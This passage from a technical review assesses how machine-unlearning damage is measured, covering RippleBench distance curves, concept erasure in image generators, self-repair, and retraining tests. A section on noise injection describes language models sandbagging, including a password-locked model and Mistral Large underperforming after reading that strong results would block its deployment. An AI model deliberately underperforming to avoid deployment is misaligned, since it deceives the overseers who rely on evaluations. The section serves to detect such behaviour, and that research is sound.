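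The workers also answered some of the questions. They got 75.8% right with the extracted facts and 47.6% without, and neither figure changed much with distance. However, they saw only questions that Claude had classified as easy, because many of the topics were too specialised for them. The original Llama model provides better evidence that difficulty is even, because its accuracy stays high at every distance. But RippleBench includes questions that the original model got wrong, and those can't show damage. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) avoids this problem in a study of unlearning and named entities by including an entity only if the original model scores at least 0.5 on each of three probes of its knowledge.

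A less obvious problem is that one question can appear at many distances. An unlearning run targets all the hazardous biology together, but the benchmark measures distance from each seed separately. An article at rank 5 from one seed may be at rank 700 from another, and its questions count at both. By the published totals, each question appears at nearly eight distances on average.

Averaging across seeds can make damage look more widespread than it is. Suppose unlearning lowers scores by 20 points on every topic within rank 50 of any seed and has no effect elsewhere. If 30% of the questions at rank 400 from one seed are within rank 50 of another, the curve will show a loss of 6 points at rank 400. Rinberg and colleagues mention keeping only each topic's smallest distance, but chose averaging because it is simpler. The smallest distance would better measure how far a question is from the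 forgotten material.

### Eight methods on the same model

Che and colleagues made the eight altered models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one each with gradient difference (GradDiff), RMU, RMU+LAT, RepNoise, ELM, representation rerouting, TAR and PB&J. All eight score well below the original model at rank 1. GradDiff and TAR score more than 25% below it, while RMU+LAT, representation rerouting and PB&J lose less. Accuracy generally recovers with distance, though some loss remains past rank 50.

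With ELM, accuracy recovers most smoothly as distance from the forgotten topic increases. RMU strongly suppresses accuracy on the target topics, and some of that loss extends to nearby ones. GradDiff and TAR cause steep losses at all distances, while representation rerouting and PB&J leave accuracy on distant topics close to its original level.

Representation disruption most likely explains the loss on distant topics for GradDiff and TAR. Topics such as Berkeley DB, a piece of database software, have little in common with anthrax except the general machinery a model needs to read a question and choose an answer. But disruption explains only the part of the loss that is the same across all topics. The extra loss near the target could still come from removal or a block.

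ELM's smooth curve is also consistent with several mechanisms. In the toy memory, projection (which destroys the fact) and a soft gate (which hides it) produced the same slope. Averaging over many hard gates produced a similar one.

Versions of the paper differ on whether damage falls abruptly or gradually with distance from the forgotten topic. In an earlier, anonymous version, Rinberg and colleagues concluded that unlearning often creates "sharp discontinuities rather than smooth gradients", and that damage depended mostly on whether a topic came from WMDP. That version also described gradual decay for most methods, and the latest version keeps only that description. Both versions tested the same eight methods on the same base model, but the benchmark grew from 46,351 topics to 70,706.

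### The gap between WMDP and its neighbours

The most striking result is what Rinberg and colleagues call the "bomb-next-door" gap. Unlearned models do badly on WMDP itself but much better on questions about the nearest topics in RippleBench. They conclude that unlearning is narrowly localised to specific examples, and suggest that current methods suppress "surface forms" without changing the underlying concepts. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

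1. The unlearned model fails the WMDP questions.
2. It answers many questions about the nearest topics correctly.
3. Those questions require the same concepts as the WMDP questions.
4. The two sets of questions are otherwise comparable in difficulty, style and format.
5. So the model still has the concepts, and unlearning only changed how it responds to certain wordings.

The scores support the first two steps, but the next claim, that neighbouring questions require the same concepts, is doubtful. The nearest topic to horizontal gene transfer is homologous recombination, which is a different process and a standard part of genetics. A model could lose hazardous facts about horizontal gene transfer and still understand homologous recombination. Damage would also drop sharply just outside the target if the removal were exact, as it did with subtraction in the toy memory. The gap therefore can't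 show whether a removal was successful or superficial.

Rinberg and colleagues reported in the earlier version that the gap already exists at distance 0, where RippleBench uses new questions about the seed topics. This is a better comparison, but two questions on the same topic can test different facts. A WMDP question might be about how anthrax toxin works, while the new question is about who discovered the bacterium. The result also weakens the case that distance causes the gap. If accuracy jumps when only the source of the questions changes, the source is the most likely cause.

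#### Different sources

Experts wrote the WMDP questions with an attacker in mind, while Claude wrote the RippleBench questions from Wikipedia articles. The unlearning data had a similar split. Che and colleagues trained models to change on text from biology papers and stay the same on text from Wikipedia, and RippleBench then tested those models on facts from Wikipedia.

That could produce the gap in two ways. The models might have learned to recognise technical writing and respond badly to it, which is close to what Rinberg and colleagues suspect. Or they might really have lost facts that appear mostly in papers, while the retain set protected those that appear in encyclopaedias.

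The models can't have learned to fail the particular WMDP questions, because those weren't in the forget set. The Center for AI Safety's *WMDP Benchmark* collection lists the biology forget corpus as a separate dataset from the test. Che and colleagues did use WMDP scores to choose the best of eight saved versions of each model, which would favour versions that happened to do badly on it. But with 1,273 questions, the standard error of a 25% score is only about 1.2 points, so this selection is unlikely to explain a large gap.

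#### Difficulty and answer letters

The original Llama model scored 70% on the WMDP biology questions in Che and colleagues' evaluation and 73.2% in a LessWrong post, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*. It also does well on RippleBench, so the two benchmarks seem unlikely to differ much in average difficulty. But if the model's margins are smaller on specialist questions than on encyclopaedic ones, even uniform damage would produce a gap.

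The uneven distribution of correct answers across letters is a more serious problem. The right answer in RippleBench is C 44% of the time and D only 8% of the time, so a model that has lost all its knowledge could score anywhere from 8% to 44%, depending on which letter it favours. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this imbalance doesn't affect comparisons with the original model, because both models answer the same questions. That is true only if unlearning doesn't change which letters the model favours, and there is no reason to assume this. Shuffling the options would solve the problem.

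#### Ambiguous neighbours and the choice of axis

Rinberg and colleagues think words with several meanings may explain part of the gap. "Mole", for example, is a unit in chemistry and an animal in zoology. The effect is probably small, because fewer than 1% of the matches they reviewed by hand were surprising for any reason. Even if accuracy on those matches were 45 points higher than on real neighbours, the average would rise by less than half a point.

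The choice of axis matters more, because plotting accuracy against rank gives a much larger gap than plotting it against the cosine distance between embeddings. An article at rank 1 can be almost identical to its seed or quite different from it. Changing the axis doesn't change the model's answers, but it does change which questions are grouped at the first point on the curve. The order of the methods and the recovery with distance are the same on both axes, so those findings are more reliable than the size of the gap.

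#### A better test of wording

A direct test would keep the facts in the WMDP questions but change the wording, for instance by rewriting each question in the style of an encyclopaedia. A model that failed the original questions but passed the rewritten ones would still have the knowledge. If it failed both, the wording would be unlikely to explain the failures.

*DUSK* (2026) tests the difference between losing a text and losing its content more directly than RippleBench does. The benchmark's documents contain some facts unique to the forget set and some that other documents share, so an experimenter knows which facts a method should remove. The nine methods tested often removed the surface text, but they either erased shared facts as well or failed to forget the target content fully. This is better evidence that the two kinds of loss are different, though it doesn't show which one happened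 in the RippleBench models.

### Does the curve identify the method?

Rinberg and colleagues also ran the benchmark on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and a compressed version of Yi-34B after applying ELM. The damage curves were nearly identical to the one for Llama, which the researchers take as a sign that the curve depends on the unlearning method and not on the base model. If so, a damage curve might help identify which unlearning method was used.

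The evidence for this is thin. Zephyr-7B is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, so the four models represent only three independent families. The paper also says the RMU comparison covers four families, but it lists RMU runs only for Llama and Zephyr.

A signature also has to differ more between methods than between models. The paper partly contradicts its claim of a signature by reporting that the curves for all eight methods have broadly similar shapes and differ mainly in overall accuracy. It attributes the shared rises and falls to every model having answered the same questions. ELM's curve could therefore look the same on four models simply because most curves on this benchmark look alike.

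The overall level of damage depends on how strongly the developer applied the method. Methods that remove more knowledge of the target topic also tend to remove more knowledge of distant topics, and this pattern holds across the saved versions of each model. The total amount of damage alone might therefore explain most of the variation. Dunn and Kirsner's test is meant to rule out this possibility. Gentler settings for TAR might give a curve much like RMU's.

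A fair test of the signature idea would first match the methods on accuracy at rank 1. Someone would then have to identify which method produced each curve on a base model they hadn't seen before. Results for ELM on four models and RMU on two are too few for this test.

The training data can also affect the damage curve. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) describes a method that builds its own set of facts about the forgotten subject's neighbours and uses them as the retain set. Replacing that set with general Wikipedia text lowered the score on neighbouring knowledge from 0.584 to 0.564 for gradient ascent with an ordinary retain loss, and from 0.616 to 0.603 for a version with a different penalty. Scores on the forgotten subject changed by less than 0.01. These effects are small, but they came from changing only the retain set. *Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement* proposes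 a method with a separate phase to protect retained examples that closely resemble the forget set. A developer can most easily reshape the curve near the target, where it ought to be most informative.

### Other kinds of distance

RippleBench measures distance by topic, but two questions can be alike in other ways. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of neighbour that researchers have used. Direct neighbours are entities closely connected to the forgotten one. Indirect neighbours share a context with it, as Petrarch does with Benedetto Varchi, another Italian historian. Syntactic neighbours are questions with a similar sentence structure. For example, "Where was Marie Curie born?" is a syntactic neighbour of the forgotten question "Where was Benedetto Varchi born?", although the two people have little in common.

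Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, found that when a model unlearned facts about an entity, performance dropped most on syntactic neighbours, which are questions with a similar sentence structure. Using these questions as the retain set protected performance on them, and it protected other kinds of knowledge at least as well as the alternatives did. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* suggests that syntactic structure also affects the recovery of forgotten knowledge.

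This result makes the WMDP gap harder to interpret. The WMDP and RippleBench questions come from different writers, so the jump in damage between the two sets could be partly due to syntax. The slope within RippleBench is unlikely to be, because all its questions come from one model and one prompt, and their structure probably varies little with distance.

#### Private data and the Enron network

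The forgotten facts in *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) were personal details, such as email addresses, from the published emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company.

 They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on these emails and some news articles, made it unlearn the details of some people, and measured what happened to everyone else's. The forgetting score for a detail $y$ after a question $x$ is

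$$\text{FS}(x, y) = \log P_{\text{before}}(y \mid x) - \log P_{\text{after}}(y \mid x),$$

so a detail whose probability falls from 0.5 to 0.05 scores 2.3.

The team compared this score with three measures of closeness to the unlearned details. Closeness in the network of who emailed whom had almost no correlation with the score (about −0.05). Similarity between the model's activations had a somewhat higher correlation, which reached 0.36 in the last hidden layer. The dot product of the gradients had the highest, at 0.73 for gradient ascent and 0.55 for NPO.

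The first-order formula for a single ascent step predicts the gradient result, since the forgetting score is the rise in loss. The new finding is that this prediction still accounts for about half of the variance ($0.73^2 \approx 0.53$) after a full unlearning run. The comparison with activations isn't quite fair, because the two measures treat length differently. The dot product depends on the gradients' lengths as well as their directions, so it also reflects which details are easy to change, whereas the activation measure uses only direction.

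The failure of the email network doesn't show that meaning is irrelevant either. Two people who write to each other needn't have similar email addresses, and a model has no obvious reason to store those addresses together. Chen and colleagues contrast private details with general knowledge, for which they take it as established that forgetting follows logical connections. That contrast may be too sharp, since the update for "The capital of France is Paris" overlapped little with the update for the same sentence in Portuguese.

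Before unlearning, the model revealed 14.5% of the private details when asked for them directly. After gradient ascent on a fifth of the details, it revealed 0.49% of those and 0.43% of the ones that were never in the unlearning data. The control model, which never saw the emails, revealed 0.02%. By this measure, unlearning worked about as well on people it hadn't targeted as on those it had.

All the questions followed one template, which asked for a certain type of detail about a certain person. The model had most likely learned to stop answering questions of that form. Fine-tuning on 50 examples supports this explanation, because it brought recovery to about 54% for both groups, compared with 13% for the control. The comparison favours the unlearned model, which had ten passes through the examples while the control had three, but the difference is still large. The control's 13% may come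 from addresses that are easy to guess from a person's name.

RMU came closer to the control, with 18% recovery for the targeted details and 20% for the others. But its score on ordinary question answering had fallen from 27 to 8, so general disruption may be the reason.

#### From theft to bomb-making

Damage can also spread across topics that seem to share only their harmfulness. A model that has unlearned the steps for theft might also stop explaining how to make a bomb. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* reports more than 100 experiments in which models unlearned some harmful answers and were then attacked with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Training on only 100 samples cut the success rate of attacks on unseen harmful questions from over 70% to under 10%.

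The paper attributes this to similarities between harmful answers, including shared steps, common patterns of response and similar internal representations. Shared steps could in principle mean that some of the knowledge behind the unseen answers was really removed. A general block on anything that looks like harmful instructions seems more likely, because 100 answers could hardly cover the knowledge behind all the unseen ones. Attack success rates can't distinguish these explanations, because they fall whether the model has lost the knowledge or just refuses to answer. Testing the model on harmless questions that need the same chemistry would be more informative.

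Topics that are far apart on Wikipedia may be close together in whatever feature the unlearning method used. A researcher who plotted damage against semantic distance would then see a broad plateau and might mistake a selective block on harmful requests for general disruption.

### Distance curves with a retrained control

Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, measured distance in a more literal way. They worked with image classifiers, added noise to forgotten images, and compared each unlearned model with a control retrained without those images. Let $m$ be the unlearned model, $a$ the control, and $x'$ a copy of the forgotten image $x$ with noise of size up to $\tau$. If $y$ is the correct label, the "residual knowledge" around the image is

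$$r_\tau(x, y) = \frac{\Pr[m(x') = y]}{\Pr[a(x') = y]}.$$

If the unlearned model recognises 90 of 100 noisy copies and the control recognises 60, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 suggests that some trace of the image remains.

In one experiment, models had to unlearn half of the images in one class of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The control had never seen those images but still labelled 90.5% of them correctly, because it had learned the class from the other half. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy on them to 38.6%. This is far too much damage relative to the control, although it looks like incomplete forgetting when compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The ratio was below 1 even without any noise.

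By contrast, the model fine-tuned on the retained images alone still recognised every forgotten image, and its ratio stayed high as the noise increased, much like the original model's. Other methods stayed closer to the control. At a noise size of about 0.03, over 7% of the forgotten images still showed residual knowledge.

Some of that 7% may be ordinary variation between models. Two controls retrained from different random starting points would disagree about some noisy images, and comparing them would show how much disagreement to expect. Hsu and colleagues prove that some disagreement is unavoidable in high-dimensional spaces, even when the unlearned and retrained models are statistically close. This is because a small shift from any point can reach a large share of the space. The proof assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs, which is hard to verify for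 real classifiers.

The nearest equivalent for a language model would be to reword a forgotten fact by increasing amounts and compare the model's answers with a control's. Nobody appears to have published a semantic distance curve for a language model trained without the target documents, using RippleBench or a similar test. Developers can already train models on filtered data, so the experiment would need only one such model and an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered data.

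The control's curve would probably slope too, since deleting papers on dangerous viruses also deletes some ordinary virology. If it sloped as gently as ELM's, ELM's apparent collateral damage might be no more than deleting the papers would cause. If it dropped only at the target, most of ELM's slope would be unnecessary damage. A close match still wouldn't prove that ELM removed the knowledge, because a soft gate with the right width could produce the same curve.

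## Damage by strength of the intervention

Removal and suppression can cause the same damage at every distance from the target, so some researchers instead look at how damage grows as an intervention gets stronger. Strength in such a strength curve may mean the number of training steps, a multiplier on a change to the weights, or how far an experimenter pushes one component from its normal value.

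### What the shapes could mean

Every common shape has at least one cause that destroys knowledge and one that doesn't:

| Shape | Knowledge destroyed | Knowledge still stored | Training or measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual decline | Each step deletes a little more of a fact | A gate closes little by little | Questions fail abruptly, but at different strengths |
| Sudden drop | The last of several copies goes | A gate starts to block the question | A wrong answer overtakes the right one |
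| Levelling off | Nothing is left to delete | The gate is fully closed | Accuracy reaches chance, or the loss function stops pushing |
| Fall and recovery | Later training teaches the facts again | Later training narrows the gate | The retain loss gains weight during training |

In the toy memory, for example, projection and the soft gate both gave the forgotten answer a score of $1 - s$ at strength $s$, although only projection destroyed that answer.

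The shape of a damage curve also depends on the unit used to measure strength. Suppose each training step deletes 1% of what remains of a fact. The loss is 26% after 30 steps, 45% after 60, 63% after 100 and 87% after 200, so the curve levels off. The same losses form a straight line when plotted against the fraction deleted. A gate that closed by 1% of the remaining gap at each step would produce the same losses.

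### Drift in image generators

The most direct attempt to infer a mechanism from a strength curve concerns image generators. A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion turns random noise into a picture over many small steps (50 in this case), each guided by a text prompt. Developers can try to erase a concept, such as churches or the style of Van Gogh, so that the model no longer draws it. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) proposes two accounts of what erasure does.

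In the first, avoidance, the model can still draw a church, but the prompt no longer guides it toward one, which is a form of suppression. In the second, destruction, the prompt still guides the model toward a church, but pictures of churches have become so improbable that it draws something similar instead. Destruction is broader than removal, since the published abstract describes it as reducing the likelihood of the concept, "potentially removing it entirely". Damage to shared features could also reduce that likelihood.

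Destruction and avoidance predict different curves. If the edit destroys the original concept, the output should drift further from it as the edit gets stronger, usually toward one consistent replacement. If the edit steers the model away from the concept, the output should become more like what the model draws without a prompt, and once it does, strengthening the edit further should change little.

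Lu and colleagues tested this by generating 25 images per concept at each strength. They converted the images to embeddings with CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text as lists of numbers, and measured how far the average embedding had moved. This distance grew almost linearly with strength under gradient ascent and under the task vector method, which fine-tunes a copy of the model on the concept and then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change. It grew quickly at first and then levelled off under two versions of Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD): ESD-x, which changes only the layers that connect the text to the image, and ESD-u, which changes the image network more broadly. The replacement images also varied more under ESD than under the other two methods.

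These results match the predictions, but the training methods alone could explain much of the pattern. A task vector edit moves the weights in a straight line, and almost any network's output changes roughly in proportion to small weight changes. Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, while ESD trains toward a fixed target, so the model should change little after reaching it. NPO, which limits gradient ascent, might level off too, even if it destroyed as much as gradient ascent does.

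The length of training also matters. Lu and colleagues stopped gradient ascent after 60 steps, or 10 for two of the concepts, because longer training degrades the whole model. They trained ESD for 200 steps at twice the learning rate. The 1%-per-step curve above looks almost straight over its first 60 steps but clearly curved over its first 200.

Averaging could also flatten the ESD curves. If a model draws many unrelated pictures, their average embedding stays near the average for all pictures, even if a stronger edit changes every picture. Lu and colleagues accept that the test can fail because an avoidance method may also settle on a consistent replacement.

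### Other tests of the same models

Lu and colleagues don't rely on the strength curve alone. They tried to bring back 13 erased concepts in several ways and used a classifier to check whether each picture showed the concept. Besides the methods above, they tested three others. UCE edits the text-reading weights with a formula instead of training them, RECE repeats such edits for any inputs that still produce the concept, and STEREO searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains against them. The table gives the percentage of pictures that the classifier recognised:

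| Method | Ordinary prompt | Textual inversion | Original model's first 10 steps | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
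| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |

Textual inversion uses 100 example pictures to search for an input that makes the model draw the concept, without changing the model's weights. It succeeded 71.2% of the time with UCE and 0.6% with gradient ascent. This is good but not quite conclusive evidence of suppression in the UCE model, because textual inversion can also teach a model new subjects. A model that had never seen a church might therefore score above zero, and testing a control retrained without churches would show by how much.

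*Erased or Dormant?* (2025) adds independent support, finding that concepts erased by six methods, including ESD and UCE, often came back after very little further training. It didn't test gradient ascent or task vectors.

The methods that best resist textual inversion also do the most damage to unrelated concepts. Gradient ascent, STEREO and task vectors leave accuracy on those concepts at about 52% to 60%, compared with at least 70% for the other methods. But general damage can't fully explain the result for gradient ascent. A model that still draws unrelated things correctly half the time ought to draw a surviving concept far more than 0.6% of the time, given the right input. Either the concept is mostly gone or the damage is much worse near it, and this test can't distinguish between the two.

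Other tests give a different ranking. Task vectors resist textual inversion, but when Lu and colleagues cut a square out of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* and had the model fill it in, the result was still recognisable. The square covered only about 19% of the picture, so even a model with no knowledge of Van Gogh might have continued the swirls from the rest of the picture.

A fairer measure is how closely the filled-in part alone matches the concept. The original model scored 29.5, the task vector model 25.9, gradient ascent 24.8 and ESD-u 23.9. By this measure, the ESD-u model lost slightly more than the gradient ascent model, the opposite of what the strength curves suggest. But scores varied by 2 or 3 points, so the small gaps are weak evidence of a real difference.

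STEREO looks thorough on most tests. When the original model drew the first 5 of the 50 steps and the STEREO model finished the picture, the concept appeared 3.2% of the time. With 10 steps from the original model, it appeared 21.2% of the time.

Even gradient ascent isn't clearly a case of removal. Adding noise at each step of image generation sometimes brought back a church when textual inversion had failed, including in gradient ascent and STEREO models. Lu and colleagues picked the best of 24 noisy attempts each time, so some of these successes may be due to chance. On their project page, they conclude that most current methods rely on avoidance. The strength curve is consistent with that conclusion for ESD, but textual inversion is much stronger evidence.

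### Checkpoints from language models

Language models produce a wider range of curves. Rinberg and colleagues ran RippleBench, their test of how damage varies with distance from the target, on all eight versions that Che and colleagues had saved during each unlearning run. Accuracy fell steadily under RMU. It dropped sharply near the target in the early ELM versions and then partly recovered. Accuracy under GradDiff also fell and partly recovered, which Rinberg and colleagues describe as overshooting followed by partial correction.

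The recovery under ELM is some evidence about what caused the early loss. Training continued to target the forget set, and the small retain set could hardly have retaught the model most of RippleBench's topics. So if the recovery reflects real knowledge, the early versions of the model probably still had that knowledge but couldn't use it, because of either suppression or disruption. This applies only to questions that the model later answered correctly, and the loss on the others could have a different explanation. A change in the answer letter the model picks most often could also produce a partial recovery.

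It's unclear whether the contrast between RMU and ELM comes from their mechanisms or from their training schedules. The fourth saved version is the halfway point of each method's own run, so the amount of change it represents may differ between methods. A high learning rate can make almost any method overshoot, and a schedule like representation rerouting's could cause a fall and recovery by itself. With only one run per method, we also can't tell how much the curves would vary across repeated runs.

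A better experiment would train each method with constant settings until its scores stopped changing. It would do this several times at each of several weights on the forget loss. The final scores, plotted against that weight, would depend much less on the schedule. If ELM still recovered, its loss function would be a more likely cause of the recovery.

Multiple-choice accuracy can also fail to reveal severe damage. Che and colleagues' best GradDiff model lost only 12 points on MMLU. But on MT-Bench, which grades written answers, it scored 1.3 out of 10, down from the original model's 7.8, and its writing was often not fluent. A strength curve based on MT-Bench would probably show a collapse where the multiple-choice curve shows a moderate decline.

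### Self-repair

Ablation should make strength curves easier to interpret, because the experimenter knows which component they have damaged. But if switching off a layer barely changes the answers, that doesn't prove the layer was idle, because the rest of the network may have compensated for it.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention layer with that layer's output for a different prompt. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the original answer. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads in place of severed ones.

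Some late feed-forward layers also helped restore the score. They normally lower the score of the leading answer, and they lowered it less when the damaged layer no longer promoted that answer. In the middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score. A layer that contributed 1 point to an answer would therefore appear, under ablation, to have contributed only about 0.3.

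Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several model families when they ablated single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. The repair was incomplete on average and varied a lot between tokens. Sometimes it overshot, and the model did better without the head. A strength curve can therefore rise for reasons unrelated to hidden knowledge.

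Part of the effect doesn't involve any backup component. Before a model calculates its final scores, it divides its activations by a number $S$ that reflects their overall size. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$, which enlarges everything that remains. If $z$ is the original score (the logit) of the right token and $d$ is the head's direct contribution to it, a head whose contribution falls to zero changes the score by

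$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)z - \frac{S}{S'}\,d.$$

Suppose $z = 15$, $d = 0.5$ and $S/S' = 1.02$. The score then falls by only $0.51 - 0.30 = 0.21$, even though no other component behaves differently. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers, but they treat the figure as a rough guide.

Backups can also hide the importance of a group of components. In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads help complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.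 A curve plotted against the number of these heads removed could therefore start nearly flat and then drop steeply, even without a gate.

Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of each component in the intact model may not distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant part. To tell them apart, they ablate each candidate twice, once with the main heads present and once without them, and rank the candidates by how much their effect grows when the main heads are removed. Given a random pair of one known backup and one other head, this method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model.

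### Does a backup switch on?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses the shape of a strength curve to study how compensation works. A backup that switches on when something breaks should do nothing at low ablation strengths and then start to respond. A counterweight that always opposes the damaged component should relax in proportion to the damage, which gives a straight line. A single ablation gives only one point on the curve, so it can't distinguish the two.

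They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the signal from those neurons along a scale $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ a neuron has its normal activation, at $0$ it gives no information about whether the statement is true, and at $-1$ it has the activation for the opposite kind of statement. If $a$ is the normal activation, $a'$ is the activation for the matching opposite statement and $v$ is the value that an experimenter imposes, then

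$$\lambda = \frac{a + a' - 2v}{a' - a}.$$

By this measure, setting a neuron to zero can reverse or strengthen its signal instead of removing it. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 for a true statement and 1 for a false one. Setting it to zero gives $\lambda = -2$ for the true statement, so the neuron signals "false" more strongly than it normally does for the false statement. For the false statement, it gives $\lambda = 2$, which strengthens the correct signal. Averaging the results across both statements would therefore mix two opposite interventions.

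The responses of later components were close to straight lines between $\lambda = 1$ and $-1$, and levelled off beyond $-1$. Of the 81 components that the main neurons could affect, 68 responded reliably. Of these, 52 were counterweights, and the other 16 passed the signal on. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to three doses and used it to predict the responses at two doses in between. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. They conclude that the apparent self-repair is the release of opposition that was already there.

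This is a better use of a strength curve than most, because it compares two specific mechanisms, measures the dose in natural units and tests the line on new doses. But each point is an average over hundreds of statements. If a backup switched on abruptly at a different dose for each statement, the average could still be a straight line. Plotting the statements separately would help show whether this happens. Ahmad and colleagues also note that their intermediate doses can't rule out every other smooth curve.

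Experiments on self-repair damage a model while it runs, without changing its weights. Unlearning changes the weights over many steps and may weaken the backups along with everything else, so it's unclear how much self-repair affects unlearning curves. Still, a flat stretch at low strength is poor evidence that the intervention missed the relevant knowledge, because the intervention may have damaged one copy of that knowledge while another still supplied the answer.

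### Noise that improves performance

The most informative strength curves may be those where performance rises when it would be expected to fall. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added random noise to the weights of models that were sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). They tried 100 noise levels with five random seeds each, and divided the best accuracy by the accuracy without noise. This ratio was between 1.18 and 10.29 for sandbagging models, compared with 1.00 to 1.14 for models doing their best.

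Some of these models had instructions to do badly. Others were password-locked, including a version of Mistral-7B that hid its knowledge of WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge test. Adding noise roughly tripled its score without the password but had almost no effect with the password. In a third kind of test, Mistral Large had no instruction to fail, but it read a note saying that the developers wouldn't deploy it if it did too well at arithmetic. Without noise, it solved 66.6% of 30 problems, while two of the noisy versions solved all 30. A model with a two-thirds chance on each problem would get all 30 right about once in 190,000 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

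Noise can improve a score when it damages a block on a model's knowledge more than it damages the knowledge itself. Suppose a model's weights contain 80% of the answers to a test, but a block withholds three-quarters of them, so the model scores 20%. If noise destroys a tenth of the knowledge and half of the block, the weights still contain 72% of the answers and the block withholds only 37.5% of those, so the score rises to $72\% \times 0.625 = 45\%$. Random noise contains no information about the answers, so a large rise indicates that the information was already in the weights.

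Some of the apparent improvement comes from selection, because choosing the best of 500 noisy models requires the answer key. Selection probably accounts for most of the small gains in models that were not deliberately underperforming. Noise can also raise a below-chance score by making the answers random. The ratio of 10.29 came from a model that must have scored about 10% or less without noise, on science questions that mostly have four options. Random answers alone would raise a score of 10% to about 25%, a ratio of 2.5. A score that far below chance is also a sign that the model can identify the right answer and avoid it.

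A rise also doesn't show that anyone hid the knowledge on purpose. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that noise sometimes improved the performance of sandbagging models, but the method was "unreliable" and couldn't distinguish sandbagging from innocent underperformance. For instance, a model might do badly because it misunderstands the format of a test, and noise might disrupt that habit.

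If the score doesn't rise, the knowledge may still be there. In the example above, noise that destroyed half of the knowledge and only a tenth of the block would lower the score from 20% to 13%. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the noise disrupting the sandbagging more than the ability under test, and they expect weaker results on harder tasks, which may rely on more fragile abilities. They also didn't test unlearned models. RMU, for example, changes how a model represents dangerous text from an early layer onward, and random noise isn't particularly likely to reverse that change. An RMU model could keep all its knowledge of biology and still get steadily worse as the noise increased.

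## Whether forgotten facts return when other facts are retaught

Random noise is a crude way to undo a specific change to a model's weights, and retraining usually works better. But if lost facts return after retraining, the model may simply have learned them again from the training data. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by retraining a model on some of the facts it has unlearned and testing it on others.

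The test needs facts that give no clue to one another. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out when Pac-Man came out. A developer makes the model unlearn all the facts. An evaluator then retrains it on some of them, T, and tests it on the rest, V. If T contains no information about V and the model can answer questions about V again, that knowledge must have still been in its weights, so it doesn't count as removed under the mutual-information criterion.

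Retraining on one set of forgotten facts (T) can bring back another set (V) if the same block hides both. In the toy memory, training on Madrid could open the soft gate, and Paris then returned without any training on France.

Earlier researchers often counted how many training steps a model needed to relearn the forgotten facts themselves. Deeb and Roger object that this count has no reliable baseline, because nobody knows how fast a model should learn facts it has truly lost.

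### Deeb and Roger's results

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B. The model retrained on 628 facts and then answered questions about another 157. Deeb and Roger ran each test with two different choices of V and averaged the scores. They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Facts | Where the model learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major 20th-century events | Original training |
| MMLU | General knowledge, in categories with little overlap | Original training |
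| WMDP-Deduped | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity, without overlapping questions | Original training |
| Random Birthdays | Birth years of invented people | Fine-tuning before the experiment |

The unlearning methods compared were gradient difference, RMU and random incorrect answer, which trains the model on sentences that state each wrong option as if it were true. In the main comparison, unlearning was allowed to lower accuracy on the retain set by at most 5%. The unlearning data consisted of ordinary sentences, while retraining and testing used four-option questions.

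The main result is a ratio called the recovery rate:

$$R = \frac{\text{accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on V of the original model after retraining}}.$$

The original model gets the same retraining because fine-tuning can improve scores on facts it doesn't teach. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports that early in fine-tuning on new facts, the small language model OLMo 2 1B's recall of old facts rose from 87% to about 93%, although the training data repeated none of them.

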